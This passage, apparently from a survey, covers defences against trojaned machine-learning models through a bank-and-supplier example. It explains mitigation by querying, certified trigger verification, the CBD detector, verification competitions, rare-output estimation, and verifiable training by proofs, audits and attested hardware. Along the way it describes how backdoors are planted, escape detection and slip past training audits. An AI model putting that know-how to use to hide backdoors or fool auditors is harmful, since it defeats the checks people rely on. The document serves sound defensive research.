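The attacker also keeps some influence, because he can choose where the answer falls within the tolerance. The bank can limit this by adding a random offset to the answer and then rounding to a multiple of 1,000 dollars. Shifting the answer by up to 100 dollars then changes the rounded figure at most 10% of the time.

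### Averaging medians

An improved version removes the attacker's influence on the average prediction. It assumes that the noise in the true labels is symmetric and independent of the application. The mitigator uses labelled examples to measure how far the suspect model is from the truth, and subtracts this bias from its estimates. It uses separate examples for the bias and the estimates, since errors that depended on each other could make the result lopsided again.

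The corrected estimates are spread symmetrically around the right answer, but up to a third of them may be very far from it. A standard way to handle such outliers is the median of means. It divides the estimates into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. It fails here because almost every large group contains an outlier, and a single outlier can make a group's average badly wrong.

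Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues reverse the order and use the mean of medians. With a million estimates, they would form 1,000 groups of 1,000, take the median of each group and average the medians. A median stays within the reasonable range as long as most of its group does. If a third of the estimates fall outside that range, the chance that they form a majority in even one group is below 10^−20. Because the estimates are symmetric, each median is right on average, and so is the final answer.

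The theorem states that errors then grow by a factor of only n^0.9 if n is large enough and the mitigator uses about √n · ln n labelled examples. By the theorem's formula, however, n must exceed 10^51 quantities. At realistic sizes, the bound is useful only with a lot of data. With 100 million labelled examples and a model that is within δ/n on 90% of inputs, the answer is within δ with 99.9% probability. The basic method would guarantee only 20δ from a model that precise. But a bank with that many examples could fit a linear formula to 100 quantities itself.

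### Curved relationships

If the labels are close to a polynomial of degree d, the mitigator queries d + 1 points on each line instead of two, fits a curve through them and reads off its value at x*. With 100 quantities and a polynomial of degree 2, about 8,300 queries reduce the chance of failure to one in a million. The number of queries would be the same for 1,000 quantities, although learning the whole polynomial would then require finding 501,501 coefficients.

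But errors can grow by a factor of 4(80nd²)^d, which is about 4 billion for n = 100 quantities and degree d = 2. To guarantee a prediction to within 100 dollars, the bank would need a model accurate to a few millionths of a cent.

No algorithm that recovers the true value can avoid this kind of growth entirely. Consider two functions on a ball of radius 1 in 100 dimensions, one that is zero everywhere and one that equals 1 minus the squared distance from the centre. They differ by 1 at the centre but by less than 0.1 on more than 99% of the ball, because nearly all of its volume lies close to the surface. If a bank's model always outputs zero, the bank cannot tell from the model which function is the true one, and the attacker can submit the centre as his application.

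| True labels | Required accuracy of the suspect model | Accuracy after mitigation | Queries | Extra labelled examples | Learning from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to a Fourier-heavy rule | Wrong on at most (τ/12)² of inputs | Wrong on little more than (τ/6)² of inputs | Polynomial in n and 1/τ | Yes | No known polynomial-time method for some of these rules |
| Nearly linear, basic method | Within δ/(20n) on 99% of inputs | Within δ | Independent of n | None | At least on the order of n examples |
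| Linear with harmless noise | Within δ/n on 90% of inputs | Within δ, given enough examples, and right on average | Two per labelled example | Yes | At least on the order of n examples |
| Nearly a polynomial of degree d | Within δ/(4(80nd²)^d) on a share 1 − 1/(20d) of inputs | Within δ | Proportional to d, independent of n | None | A number of examples that grows like a power of n, with an exponent proportional to d |

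### Why there is no general cleaner

A mitigator's only advantage over a learner that starts from scratch is that it can query the suspect model on inputs of its choice. Vitaly Feldman proved in 2009 that such queries do not help a learner that must work for every distribution of inputs. The learner can draw a large enough random sample, treat it as the whole population, and look up the answer to any query about that population in the sample, so it does not need the model. If the supplier is honest and f is exactly right, cleaning f amounts to learning with queries. A mitigator that works for every distribution therefore cannot be substantially faster than a learner that uses only examples.

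Even with a fixed distribution of inputs, the labels may have no pattern. If a coin toss decided each label, the model's answer on one input would provide no information about the label of any other input. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that a mitigator can then do no better than a learner given about twice as many random examples as the mitigator's examples and queries combined.

Querying the model does help with some patterns. Suppose an application is good exactly when the customer ticked an even number of boxes from some unknown set, and a few of the recorded labels are wrong. Cryptographers widely believe that no efficient method can find the set from random examples. But the rule has only one nonzero Fourier coefficient, so the Goldreich–Levin search finds the set quickly by querying a model that is wrong on fewer than one in 144 applications.

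Real tasks are unlike the cases the theorems cover. The first construction needs every combination of ticks to be equally likely, and the others need inputs spread evenly over a convex region. Real loan forms meet neither condition because, for example, income and loan size rise together. There is also no reason to think that the correct labels for photographs are close to a low-degree polynomial in the pixels. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and ask whether mitigation might also be possible for broader families of distributions that are common in real data. Their methods use only black-box access, so a mitigator that uses the model's weights might do better.

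### Who chooses the trigger

In the run-time game that Christiano and colleagues study, the attacker chooses the distribution of inputs and the original function, and the trigger is chosen at random. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues reverse these roles. The inputs and labels come from nature, and the attacker can submit any loan application. This is more realistic for a bank whose supplier sells triggers to the bank's customers, but it requires strong assumptions about the bank's loans.

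The goals differ too. The defender in the game has to work out what the original function would have answered, without labelled examples from a trusted source. A mitigator only has to produce an accurate answer that does not depend on the attacker's choices. It can also tolerate some label noise, whereas the game assumes that the original function is exactly right. However, the game's main theorem covers any class of functions with a small enough VC dimension, without assuming that inputs are evenly distributed.

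Mitigation also avoids having to reconstruct the rule for triggers, a task that Kaneko explicitly distinguishes from removing the behaviour.

### When recomputing an answer beats flagging the input

*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) shows that a defender can sometimes correct a model's answer when flagging malicious inputs would fail. In this paper, the defender trains the model honestly, so there is no trojan, and the attacker sends inputs meant to mislead the model.

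In an ordinary defence, the defender publishes a finished model and a rule for flagging suspicious inputs. The defence succeeds if every attacker within some limit either fails to fool the model or triggers flags at a noticeably different rate from ordinary users. In an active defence, the defender uses extra data or computing time to work out the final answers after seeing the inputs.

Gluch and colleagues construct a task for which only the active defence works, assuming that several advanced cryptographic tools exist. One of these is a form of fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it. If the defender trains on a million examples, another 1,000 at the time of answering are enough, up to constant factors, to withstand attackers who also have a million. Without that extra step, an attacker with 1,000 examples, up to logarithmic factors, can fool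 any accurate published model without noticeably changing how often inputs are flagged. Gluch and colleagues prove a similar result for computing time.

The task is generative, meaning that an input can have many valid answers. For classification, such as approving or refusing loans, every task that is easy enough to learn provably has either a working ordinary defence or a single attack that fools every defender. This result applies when the stronger side has more than roughly the square of the weaker side's computing power.

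An active defender needs enough data and computing power of his own to produce good answers. A bank that outsourced its model because it lacked these resources would have to get good answers from the suspect model, which is possible only if the true labels have a structure that a mitigator can use.

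## Proving that no trigger of a stated kind works

The bank can prove more about a finished model if it first decides which triggers to consider. Suppose it buys a network that reads handwritten digits on cheques, where each digit is a 28×28 greyscale image. The bank worries that someone could make the network read any digit as a 9 by adding a mark of at most 3×3 pixels, with the same pattern and position on every image.

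For a network N, a target digit t and a success rate θ, the bank wants to prove that

for every position p and every pattern s, Pr[N(x with s at p) = t] < θ.

The probability is over ordinary images x that the network classifies correctly and that do not already show t. A pattern violates the claim only if it works on many images. A claim that no patch changes any answer would usually be false, because even networks without trojans have adversarial examples. The claim applies whether or not anybody planted the trigger.

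The bank cannot try every pattern. A 3×3 patch fits into the image in 26 × 26 = 676 positions, and each of its nine pixels can take any of 256 shades, which gives 2^72 patterns at each position. At a billion patterns a second, trying them all on a single image would take about 100 million years.

### Bounding all patterns at once

*Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) takes one image and one patch position, lets each of the nine pixels in the patch have any value from black to white, and keeps the rest of the image fixed. A single layer-by-layer calculation then gives bounds on each neuron's value that hold for all 2^72 possible patterns. If the highest possible score for 9 is below the lowest possible score for some other digit, no patch at that position can make the network read this image as a 9.

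The simplest bounds, a lowest and a highest value for each neuron, are often too loose. Suppose a patch is one pixel with value v between 0 and 1, and two neurons output 2v − 1 and 1 − 2v, with negative results replaced by zero. Each neuron can reach 1, so the separate ranges allow their sum to reach 2, but the sum never exceeds 1 because the two are never positive together. Pham and Sun use a method called DeepPoly, which also keeps a formula for each bound. Here the formulas bound the first neuron by v and the second by 1 − v, so the sum is at most 1. If the sum is the score for the digit 9 and another digit always scores 1.5, DeepPoly proves that no value of v makes the model answer 9, which the separate ranges cannot prove.

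When the bounds don't rule out an attack on an image, they still give conditions that a successful patch must meet. Suppose one image can be fooled only if v is above 0.7, and another only if v is below 0.4. Each image is vulnerable, but no single patch fools both. For each of the 676 positions, Pham and Sun collect the conditions from several images and pass them to a constraint solver, a program that looks for values meeting all the conditions or proves that none exist.

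Because the bounds are loose, the solver may find a patch that does not work on the real network, so the tool tests the patch. If the patch fails, the tool searches for a working one by repeated small improvements. If that search also fails, the tool reports "unknown".

### From a few images to a success rate

The solver can prove that no patch fools the model on every image in a set. Pham and Sun combine such proofs with random sampling to bound a trigger's success rate. A trigger that works on 90% of images works on all five images in a random set with probability 0.9^5, or 59%. If such a trigger exists, at most 41% of random sets of five can be free of a common trigger. The tool draws many sets and counts how many it can prove free. If the true share among all possible sets is above 41%, no 3×3 trigger works 90% of the time. The result has a small probability of error because the images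 are sampled, but it covers every 3×3 pattern.

The sets cannot be very small or very large. A patch can often fool the model on a single image, so sets of one image would rarely pass. Large sets take longer to check, and nearly all of them have to pass before the test can rule out a trigger.

With Pham and Sun's settings, the test ends after 95 sets if the tool clears every one, which is more than this case needs. If the bank decided in advance to draw six sets and accept the network only if the tool cleared all six, it would accept a network with a 90% trigger less than 0.5% of the time, since 0.41^6 is about 0.0047. But the longer test can tolerate some failures. For one target digit, it reached a positive result after 188 sets, although the tool had failed to clear some of them.

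They ran this test on six small networks trained on clean MNIST images. For triggers with a 90% success rate and sets of five images, three networks passed for all ten target digits and a fourth passed for nine. The smallest network, with about 8,000 weights, took half an hour per digit on average. The largest network to pass for every digit has about 50,000 weights and took nearly six hours. When they lowered the success rate to 80%, more runs reached the time limit of two or ten hours.

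Networks with up to about 2.9 million weights passed a much weaker test, which took up to four hours per digit. It showed only that no single patch makes the network assign all of the first 100 test images to the target digit, leaving out images the network misread or already assigned to that digit, so a trigger that works on 99% of images could still exist.

In one network that nobody had tampered with, the tool found two patches that each worked at least 80% of the time. An attacker who found them could use them like planted triggers. Pham and Sun also trained 45 networks on data poisoned with a white square. The attack succeeded in 33 of them, and the tool recovered the square in each, taking 50 seconds on average.

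A proof for 3×3 patches also covers any smaller mark that fits inside one, but not a trigger that changes from image to image. For triggers that span the whole image, Pham and Sun expect the bounds to become so loose that the tool will often return no answer.

### An alarm with a stated range

*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) describes a detector whose guarantee depends on how much a trigger changes an image and how well the trigger withstands noise. The detector requires no assumptions about the trigger's shape or position.

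CBD, short for "certified backdoor detector", takes one image from each class and makes 1,024 noisy copies of it. It records what share of the copies the network assigns to each class, averages these shares over all the images and uses the largest average as the network's score. With four classes, each class averages about 25% in a clean network, because most copies stay in their own class. In a trojaned network, images with the trigger lie in a region that the network assigns to the target class. If the trigger is small, some noisy copies of ordinary images also land in that region. If 40% of the copies from the other three classes are assigned to the target class, and all of its own copies stay in it, the target class averages (1 + 3 × 0.4)/4 = 55%.

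The bank decides which scores are suspicious by training up to 100 models of its own on a small set of clean images. The set is too small to train a replacement for the model it bought, but the scores of these models show what to expect without a trojan. CBD raises an alarm if the suspect network scores higher than nearly all of them.

Let s be the score that triggers an alarm and σ the standard deviation of the noise. Let Δ be the largest distance by which the trigger moves any of the sampled images. Let π be the smallest share of noisy copies, for any of these images with the trigger added, that the network still assigns to the target class. Apart from a small error in estimating the shares, CBD is certain to detect the trojan if

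Δ < σ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(s)).

The proof uses the same bell-curve argument as randomized smoothing. With σ = 1, s = 0.4 and π = 0.9, the right-hand side is 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53. A white 3×3 square on a black background moves an image by 3, so the guarantee would cover it only if at least 99.7% of the noisy copies were still assigned to the target class.

The bank cannot check this condition for a trojan it hasn't found. But if CBD raises no alarm, the bank knows that no trigger meeting the condition works on the sampled images, even one that varies from image to image.

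The limit on false alarms assumes that the bank's own models tend to score higher than a supplier's honest models, because the bank's models were trained on less data. Xiang and colleagues found this on all four data sets they tested, but the theorem does not guarantee it for others. If the assumption holds, the expected false-alarm rate with 100 models and the usual 5% threshold is at most about 6%. Xiang and colleagues got their best detection rates by discarding the 20 highest of the 100 scores as outliers, which raises that limit to about 25%.

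In tests with random triggers that moved images by at most 0.75, the guarantee covered 98% of trojans on GTSRB, 84% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), 98% on CIFAR-10 and 40% on the harder TinyImageNet. In practice, CBD detected 100%, 100%, 98% and 72% of trojans on the same datasets, in that order, with false-alarm rates of 0%, 0%, 6% and 10%.

Xiang and colleagues also compared CBD with Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced in 2019. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign images of other classes to that class. It flags the model if one class needs a much smaller change than the rest. This can reveal what the trigger looks like, but there is no guarantee that the search will find the trigger or that a trojan's trigger will be unusually small. The table shows averages over GTSRB, SVHN and CIFAR-10, with the 20 highest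 scores discarded for CBD.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse raised an alarm | CBD raised an alarm | CBD guaranteed an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 55% | 87% | 35% |
| Chessboard pattern | 90% | 98% | 95% |
| Blended pattern | 58% | 82% | 52% |
| None (honest model) | 27% | 8% | Not applicable |

CBD neither detects nor certifies WaNet, an attack with subtle triggers that differ from image to image. Noise easily destroys these triggers, so a defender could use randomized smoothing against them instead. Xiang and colleagues hope that detection and prevention together can eventually cover all attacks, by detecting the strong trojans and disabling the weak ones. At present, a trigger that changes the image a lot and withstands noise can escape both. CBD also does not address trojans with several triggers or target classes.

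### How large a network can be

An annual competition tests tools that prove properties of neural networks. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 results list 13 tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

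The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights that has been included since 2022. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties set for VGG16. Some allowed changes to only one pixel, and others to all 150,528 input values.

Even small networks can be hard to verify. Two vision transformers in the competition have only 68,000 to 76,000 weights, but their attention layers are harder to bound. With 100 seconds per property, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties for changes of at most 1/255 per pixel. Another tool reported all 200 as proved. The developers of α,β-CROWN, who proposed this set of tests, had removed most cases with a known counterexample, so the tests might not expose a tool that reports false properties as proved.

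Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, made at least one mistake that the judges penalised. One long-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is for tools to output proofs that other programs can check.

Most of the image tests concern changes to one image at a time, but a claim about triggers has to combine many images and positions. A 3×3 patch can go in 49,284 positions on a VGG16 image, compared with 676 on an MNIST digit. Proving that VGG16 resists a small change to one photograph is therefore much easier than proving that it has no small trigger.

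Proofs of this kind are less advanced for language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a bounding method to GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, to check whether small changes to the numbers that represent a text can alter the predicted next word. The method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor chosen through experiments. Raising the factor from 1.5 to 2 removed the wrong answers seen in tests, but lowered the share of verified cases from 54% to 40% in one setting. The result is not a certificate, because nobody has proved that a factor of 2 is always enough. Even with that proof, it would not cover a trigger phrase, which replaces whole words.

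Verification works best on small networks with few inputs, where it can cover every possible input. One set of competition tests uses control networks with two to six inputs and checks whether a safety rule holds throughout their operating range. Three tools settled all 12 cases, proving the rule in six and finding counterexamples in the other six. If its loan model were small enough, the bank could try to prove that the model never approves anyone whose debts exceed ten times their income, whatever else is on the form. If the proof succeeded, the "profile-cleaning" service could not get the model to approve those applicants, even if the bank never learned the trigger.

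### Using an explanation of the model

Worst-case bounds are loose partly because the tools do not use an understanding of how the network works. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) shows how such understanding can shorten a proof. The paper studies one-layer transformers whose task is to output the largest number in a list.

For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, for example, a brute-force proof would run the model on all 16.8 million lists. If researchers know that the model attends to the largest number and copies it, they can check the two steps separately, by calculating how much more strongly it attends to each larger number than to each smaller one and how reliably it copies each number. This takes thousands of checks instead of millions.

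*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which a verifier program takes a model's weights and an explanation of how the model works, and returns a lower bound on the model's accuracy. Better explanations allow higher bounds or shorter proofs. Because the program must prove its bound from the actual weights, the bound still holds if the explanation is wrong, but it will be loose.

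The main obstacle is the parts of the weights that the explanation doesn't cover. Each may have little effect, but a worst-case proof must assume that they all push towards the wrong answer, and these errors compound. Gross and colleagues demonstrated the method only on this simple task, and even there they could not make the part of the proof about copying much shorter.

Even a proof of 99.9% accuracy would not rule out a trojan, because the model could still be wrong on more than 16,000 of the lists. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of typical behaviour. This might work for larger models, but the results would no longer be proofs.

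### Estimating very rare outputs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has tried to estimate how often a model produces particular outputs that are too rare to observe by ordinary sampling. A bank could use such an estimate to judge whether a model might ever do something disastrous.

One approach, importance sampling, deliberately picks inputs that make the output more likely, then corrects for that bias. Suppose a model misbehaves only if one particular word, out of a vocabulary of 50,000, appears in two particular places. If words are chosen at random, this happens once in 2.5 billion texts. If the sampler instead puts that word in each place half the time, a quarter of its texts trigger the misbehaviour. The true rate can then be calculated from how much the sampler favoured those texts.

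The other approach extrapolates from the model's internal activations without having to find an input that produces the output. For instance, it can split the activations into two parts, collect 1,000 examples of each, and combine them into a million pairs. This works if the two parts vary independently.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) compares importance sampling with extrapolation on small transformers, using eight kinds of text. Importance sampling was more accurate on average. For two of the models, the importance sampling methods had average errors between 2.2 and 3.3, while extrapolation had errors between 3.8 and 6.1. Giving the same estimate every time had errors of 6.5 and 6.9.

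Importance sampling is weak against trojans because the sampler has to find the trigger. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that, for the rarest outputs, importance sampling often finds no input that produces them and so estimates their probability as zero. Extrapolation tends to overestimate the probability of rare events because it treats parts of the activations as independent when they are not. The 2026 paper also describes estimating a rare event in stages. If each of nine stages keeps the most promising tenth of the inputs from the stage before, the method can reach events with a probability of one in a billion. This requires a measure of how close an input is to producing the output, but an attacker can design a trigger that has no effect until it is complete.

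### When the family includes a hidden trigger

None of these proofs contradicts the theorems about undetectable trojans, because each covers only certain triggers. A 3×3 greyscale patch holds 72 bits, too few for a typical digital signature, so Pham and Sun's proofs do not cover triggers that contain such a signature.

If the bank asked for a proof about a larger family that includes the hidden triggers, a correct and efficient verifier would have to answer "unknown", or report a trigger, for practically every honest network covered by the white-box theorems. This is because a correct verifier never clears a network that has a working trigger in the family, and an efficient test that never passes a trojaned network of this kind also fails practically every honest one.

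Even without cryptography, a verifier may take too long to finish. One set of competition tests turns logic puzzles with up to 100 yes-or-no variables into networks with a single hidden layer, built so that some permitted input produces a forbidden output exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that worked quickly on every such network would also solve every such puzzle quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no method can do that. Several tools solved all 100 puzzles in the 2026 competition, but these were randomly generated, and an attacker could choose harder ones.

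## Proving how a model was trained and that it arrived unchanged

A bank that cannot rule out a trojan in a finished model may still be able to check how the model was trained. If the company trained it on the bank's own records, with code the bank approved and random numbers the company could not influence, the company had no opportunity to plant a trojan during training. Verifiable training produces evidence that others can use to check which data, code and random numbers were used.

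### The steps of a verifiable run

1. The bank and the company agree on the training code, including the architecture, the number of steps and the rules for rounding.
2. They commit to the data and the code. A commitment is a short fingerprint that fixes a file's contents, because nobody can feasibly find a different file to match it.
3. They settle on a random seed.
4. The company trains the model. The agreed code expands the seed into the starting weights, the order of the records and every other random choice.
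5. The company delivers the weights with evidence that they came from this data, code and seed.
6. The bank checks the evidence and confirms that it refers to the weights it received.

The random seed for training has to be chosen after the data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes attacks in which a trainer invents or reorders examples so that each step moves the weights in a direction the trainer chooses. This requires knowing the current weights while choosing the data, which the trainer can't do if the seed is chosen afterwards.

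### Who supplies the random numbers

The company must not pick the seed itself, since maliciously chosen random numbers can be enough to plant a trojan. Goldwasser and colleagues list three remedies.

The simplest option is for the bank to supply the seed, for instance by tossing a coin 256 times. The code then expands the seed with a standard pseudorandom generator. If the company could design the generator, it could build a hidden pattern into the generator instead of the seed.

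Alternatively, the company can prove that it drew the numbers correctly. Choi and colleagues compute the seed from the data set, so anyone with the data can recompute it. This method suits a developer whose auditor arrives only after training. But a company that makes a billion harmless changes to one record gets a billion seeds to choose from, whereas the bank would give it only one. A billion seeds are far too few to produce a cryptographic pattern by luck, but enough to select starting weights with some property that occurs once in a million tries.

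The third remedy is a joint coin-flipping protocol, which also works if the two sides distrust each other. The company picks a random string, say 1011, and sends the bank a commitment to it. The bank answers with its own string, say 0110. The company then reveals its string, and the seed has a 1 wherever the two strings differ, which gives 1101. The seed is random if either side chose its string at random. Without the commitment, the company could wait for the bank's string and then pick one that produces the seed it wants. More parties can take part, and the seed is random as long as one of them is honest. If a party refuses to reveal its string, the others have to treat that as cheating, because otherwise a party could withdraw whenever it disliked the outcome.

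### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets the company convince the bank that a computation was correct without revealing the private inputs. The company first rewrites the training run as equations between whole numbers modulo a large prime. Most of the work in training is matrix multiplication, which consists of long sums. The sumcheck protocol lets the bank check a sum without adding it up.

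Suppose the company claims that g(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy sums to 11 over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. The company adds up the two cases for y and sends the result as a formula in x, which is 2 + 7x. The bank puts in 0 and 1, gets 2 and 9, and sees that they add up to 11.
2. The bank picks a random value for x, say 5, for which this formula gives 37. The company now has to show that g(5, 0) and g(5, 1) add up to 37, and sends the formula 11 + 15y. The bank gets 11 and 26, which is right.
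3. The bank picks a random value for y, say 4, for which the new formula gives 71. It works out g(5, 4) itself and also gets 71.

A company that claimed 12 would have to send a wrong formula in the first step. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the wrong formula almost certainly gives a wrong value at the bank's random number. The company would then have to keep lying until the last step, where the bank computes the true value.

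Checking a sum of a billion terms takes only 30 rounds. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a prime of about 2^254. If the formulas have degree two, a false sum passes with probability at most 60/2^254, or about 2 × 10^−75. If the data are private, the company proves the final value from its commitments instead of showing the bank the formula. Those commitments rely on the discrete logarithm problem being hard to solve, but a large quantum computer could solve it.

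Such a proof takes little computation to check but a lot to produce. Xia, Xu and Wang explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) that ordinary training uses 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems need about 256 bits. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value. Proving one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion weights takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, but fits on one 80-gigabyte graphics processor only because the software handles one layer at a time.

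*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a standard reference point for proving how a whole network was trained. For an image classifier with 10 million weights, Kaizen takes 15 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images. One pass through the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 has 3,125 steps, so proving it would take about 33 days, and proving 100 passes would take nearly nine years. The proof is only 1.63 megabytes, and anyone can check it in 130 milliseconds. Neither figure grows with the length of training, because each new proof also confirms the one before it.

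*zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) saves time by proving different layers and steps in parallel. According to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025), the system takes tens of seconds for a network with 10 million weights.

Proving how larger models were trained becomes feasible if the company only fine-tunes them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, so the proof covers far fewer updates. Liao and colleagues proved single LoRA steps for language models with 3 to 13 billion weights. A step on one example took 122 to 249 seconds to prove and less than 4 seconds to check. The commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds and filled 136 to 233 megabytes. Proving 10,000 steps at 249 seconds each would take 29 days, not counting the commitments. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 to 31.2 seconds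 per step, depending on the size of the add-on, and a final proof of 4.1 megabytes that a laptop can check in 181 milliseconds. At that speed, 10,000 steps would take two to four days.

These proofs take the frozen weights as given, so a proof that the company fine-tuned the original model is still valid if that model has a trojan.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves only the outcome of training, which avoids the computation needed to prove the training itself. The company commits to its model's weights, an auditor then chooses some texts, and the company proves how well the model scores on them. Proving the main operations takes 41 to 59 seconds with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds with 13 billion. The company can't tailor the model to the texts because it commits to the weights first, but an auditor who doesn't know the trigger is as unlikely to include it as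 any other tester.

### Repeating the disputed step

Instead of asking for a proof, the bank could hire an auditor to repeat the training and compare the results. If the weights differ, a judge has to decide who is at fault without a third full run. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) do this with a method from blockchain research. The company and the auditor each save fingerprints of the weights as they train. They search for the first point of disagreement by comparing fingerprints from the middle of the run, then from the middle of whichever half contains it, and so on. In a run of 78,200 steps, 17 comparisons are enough to find the step where the results first differ, and the judge has to repeat only that step.

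This requires two honest runs to give exactly the same weights, but they normally don't. Different graphics processors add numbers in different orders, which changes the last digits, and training magnifies the differences. Srivastava and colleagues compute with extra digits and round after each operation. Rounding removes most differences, but if one processor gets 2.4999 and another gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The company therefore records which way it rounded in such borderline cases, and the auditor follows the record.

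The method gave identical weights on three types of processor, both for full training of an image classifier with 23 million weights and for fine-tuning a language model with 117 million. It slowed the company down by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 and the auditor by 1.3 to 1.7. On the task that Kaizen takes 15 minutes per step to prove, training and auditing took 6 seconds. The rounding records take up a lot of storage, about 96 megabytes per step for the image classifier after compression, or 7.5 terabytes for 100 passes through CIFAR-10.

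A dishonest company could choose its borderline roundings to favour one final model over another. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the company would have too few choices to plant a particular trojan, since the auditor needed only about 25 corrections per step. But over 78,200 steps, that adds up to nearly two million yes-or-no choices. Each has a tiny effect, and nobody has shown how to exploit them or proved that they are harmless. Rounding away more digits made corrections unnecessary in the tests, so a cautious auditor could insist on that.

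The bank has to trust that at least one of its auditors is honest, and the company has to show the auditors its weights and data. The auditors also need enough computing power to train the model.

### Training transcripts

Repeating only a sample of the training would take less computation than repeating all of it. Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed this in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), mainly so that developers could prove a model is theirs. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals. A verifier repeats the training between some of these saves and accepts the record if the resulting weights are close enough to the saved ones.

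A forger can exploit a verifier that accepts approximate matches or checks only a sample of the record. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) forged records that passed verification, using a fraction of the computation that earlier attacks needed. They concluded that nobody can design a provably robust version without a better theory of how deep networks train. The original definition also counts a forgery as a success only if it takes less computation than honest training, so it doesn't cover a company that sells triggers and may be willing to use more.

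Choi and colleagues consider forgers with any feasible budget. They fix the seed and also use the fact that a network fits the examples it has just seen unusually well. At each saved point, the verifier checks whether the model does better on the examples it supposedly just trained on than on others. If it doesn't, the company probably skipped them. The effect appeared in several language models, including one with a billion weights, and the checks can take as little as 1.3% of the compute used for the original training.

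Choi and colleagues state that their checks are not provably robust and will almost certainly miss a false record that differs from the truth in only a few examples. This is a serious weakness because a trojan can take very few examples to plant. Suppose the company slips poisoned examples into 10 of 10,000 intervals and the verifier repeats 100 intervals at random. The verifier has only about a 10% chance of repeating a poisoned interval, and it might still accept that interval if the weights moved only slightly.

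### Attested hardware

Some processors can certify which programs they run. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in each chip. When a protected program starts, the chip computes a cryptographic hash of the program and shields the program's memory from the machine's owner. When the program finishes, the chip signs a statement that links the program to its data and output, and the bank checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key.

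Training runs at close to normal speed, and the evidence is a short signed report. But Xia and colleagues point out that the bank has to trust both the manufacturer and the design of the protected area. According to Srivastava and colleagues, the guarantee fails if an attacker extracts the signing key from a single graphics processor, because the attacker can then sign statements about training that never happened. Researchers extracted such keys from Intel processors in 2018.

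| Evidence | What the bank must trust | Largest model shown | Time | Size of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of full training (Abbaszadeh and colleagues) | Cryptographic assumptions | 10 million weights | 15 minutes per step of 16 images | 1.63 MB for the whole run |
| Proof of fine-tuning (Liao and colleagues) | Cryptographic assumptions and the original model | 13 billion weights, nearly all frozen | Up to 249 seconds per one-example step, plus commitments | Commitments of up to 233 MB |
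| Repeated training (Srivastava and colleagues) | One honest auditor | 117 million weights | 1.2 to 1.4 times normal, plus the auditor's run | 18 to 96 MB per step, compressed |
| Training transcript (Choi and colleagues) | Unproven assumptions about how networks train | 1 billion weights | From 1.3% extra | All saved weights |
| Attested hardware | The manufacturer and the secrecy of every chip's key | Limited mainly by the hardware | Somewhat slower than normal | A short signed report |

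No method in the table gives cryptographic evidence for the full training of a large language model. For such a model, the practical options are to trust a chip maker, pay for a second training run, or accept statistical evidence.

### What an honest run leaves open

A proof of training can be valid even if the data were poisoned. *ZKBoost* (2026), which covers a popular method of combining decision trees, guarantees that anyone who produces a valid proof knows a data set from which the agreed algorithm yields the model.

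If the data belong to the bank, it can commit to its own list of records and require proof that the company used exactly those. This stops the company from adding or leaving out examples, but it doesn't stop the bank's dishonest employee from doing so. If the data are the company's secret, the bank can't inspect them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a partial remedy called ZkAudit. The company first proves that its committed data produced its committed weights. Auditors can later ask it to compute a function of the data and weights and prove that the result is correct. The function could be a filter for poisoned examples, although an adaptive attacker could still evade it.

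Verification has a deeper problem when the bank needs the company's expertise as well as its computers. It compares what the company did with what it should have done, so a bank that cannot specify an architecture and a training procedure has nothing to check the company's work against. If the company writes the specification, it can put the trojan there and then prove that it followed the specification exactly. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this a more serious limitation than the overhead of the proofs, and leave it unsolved.

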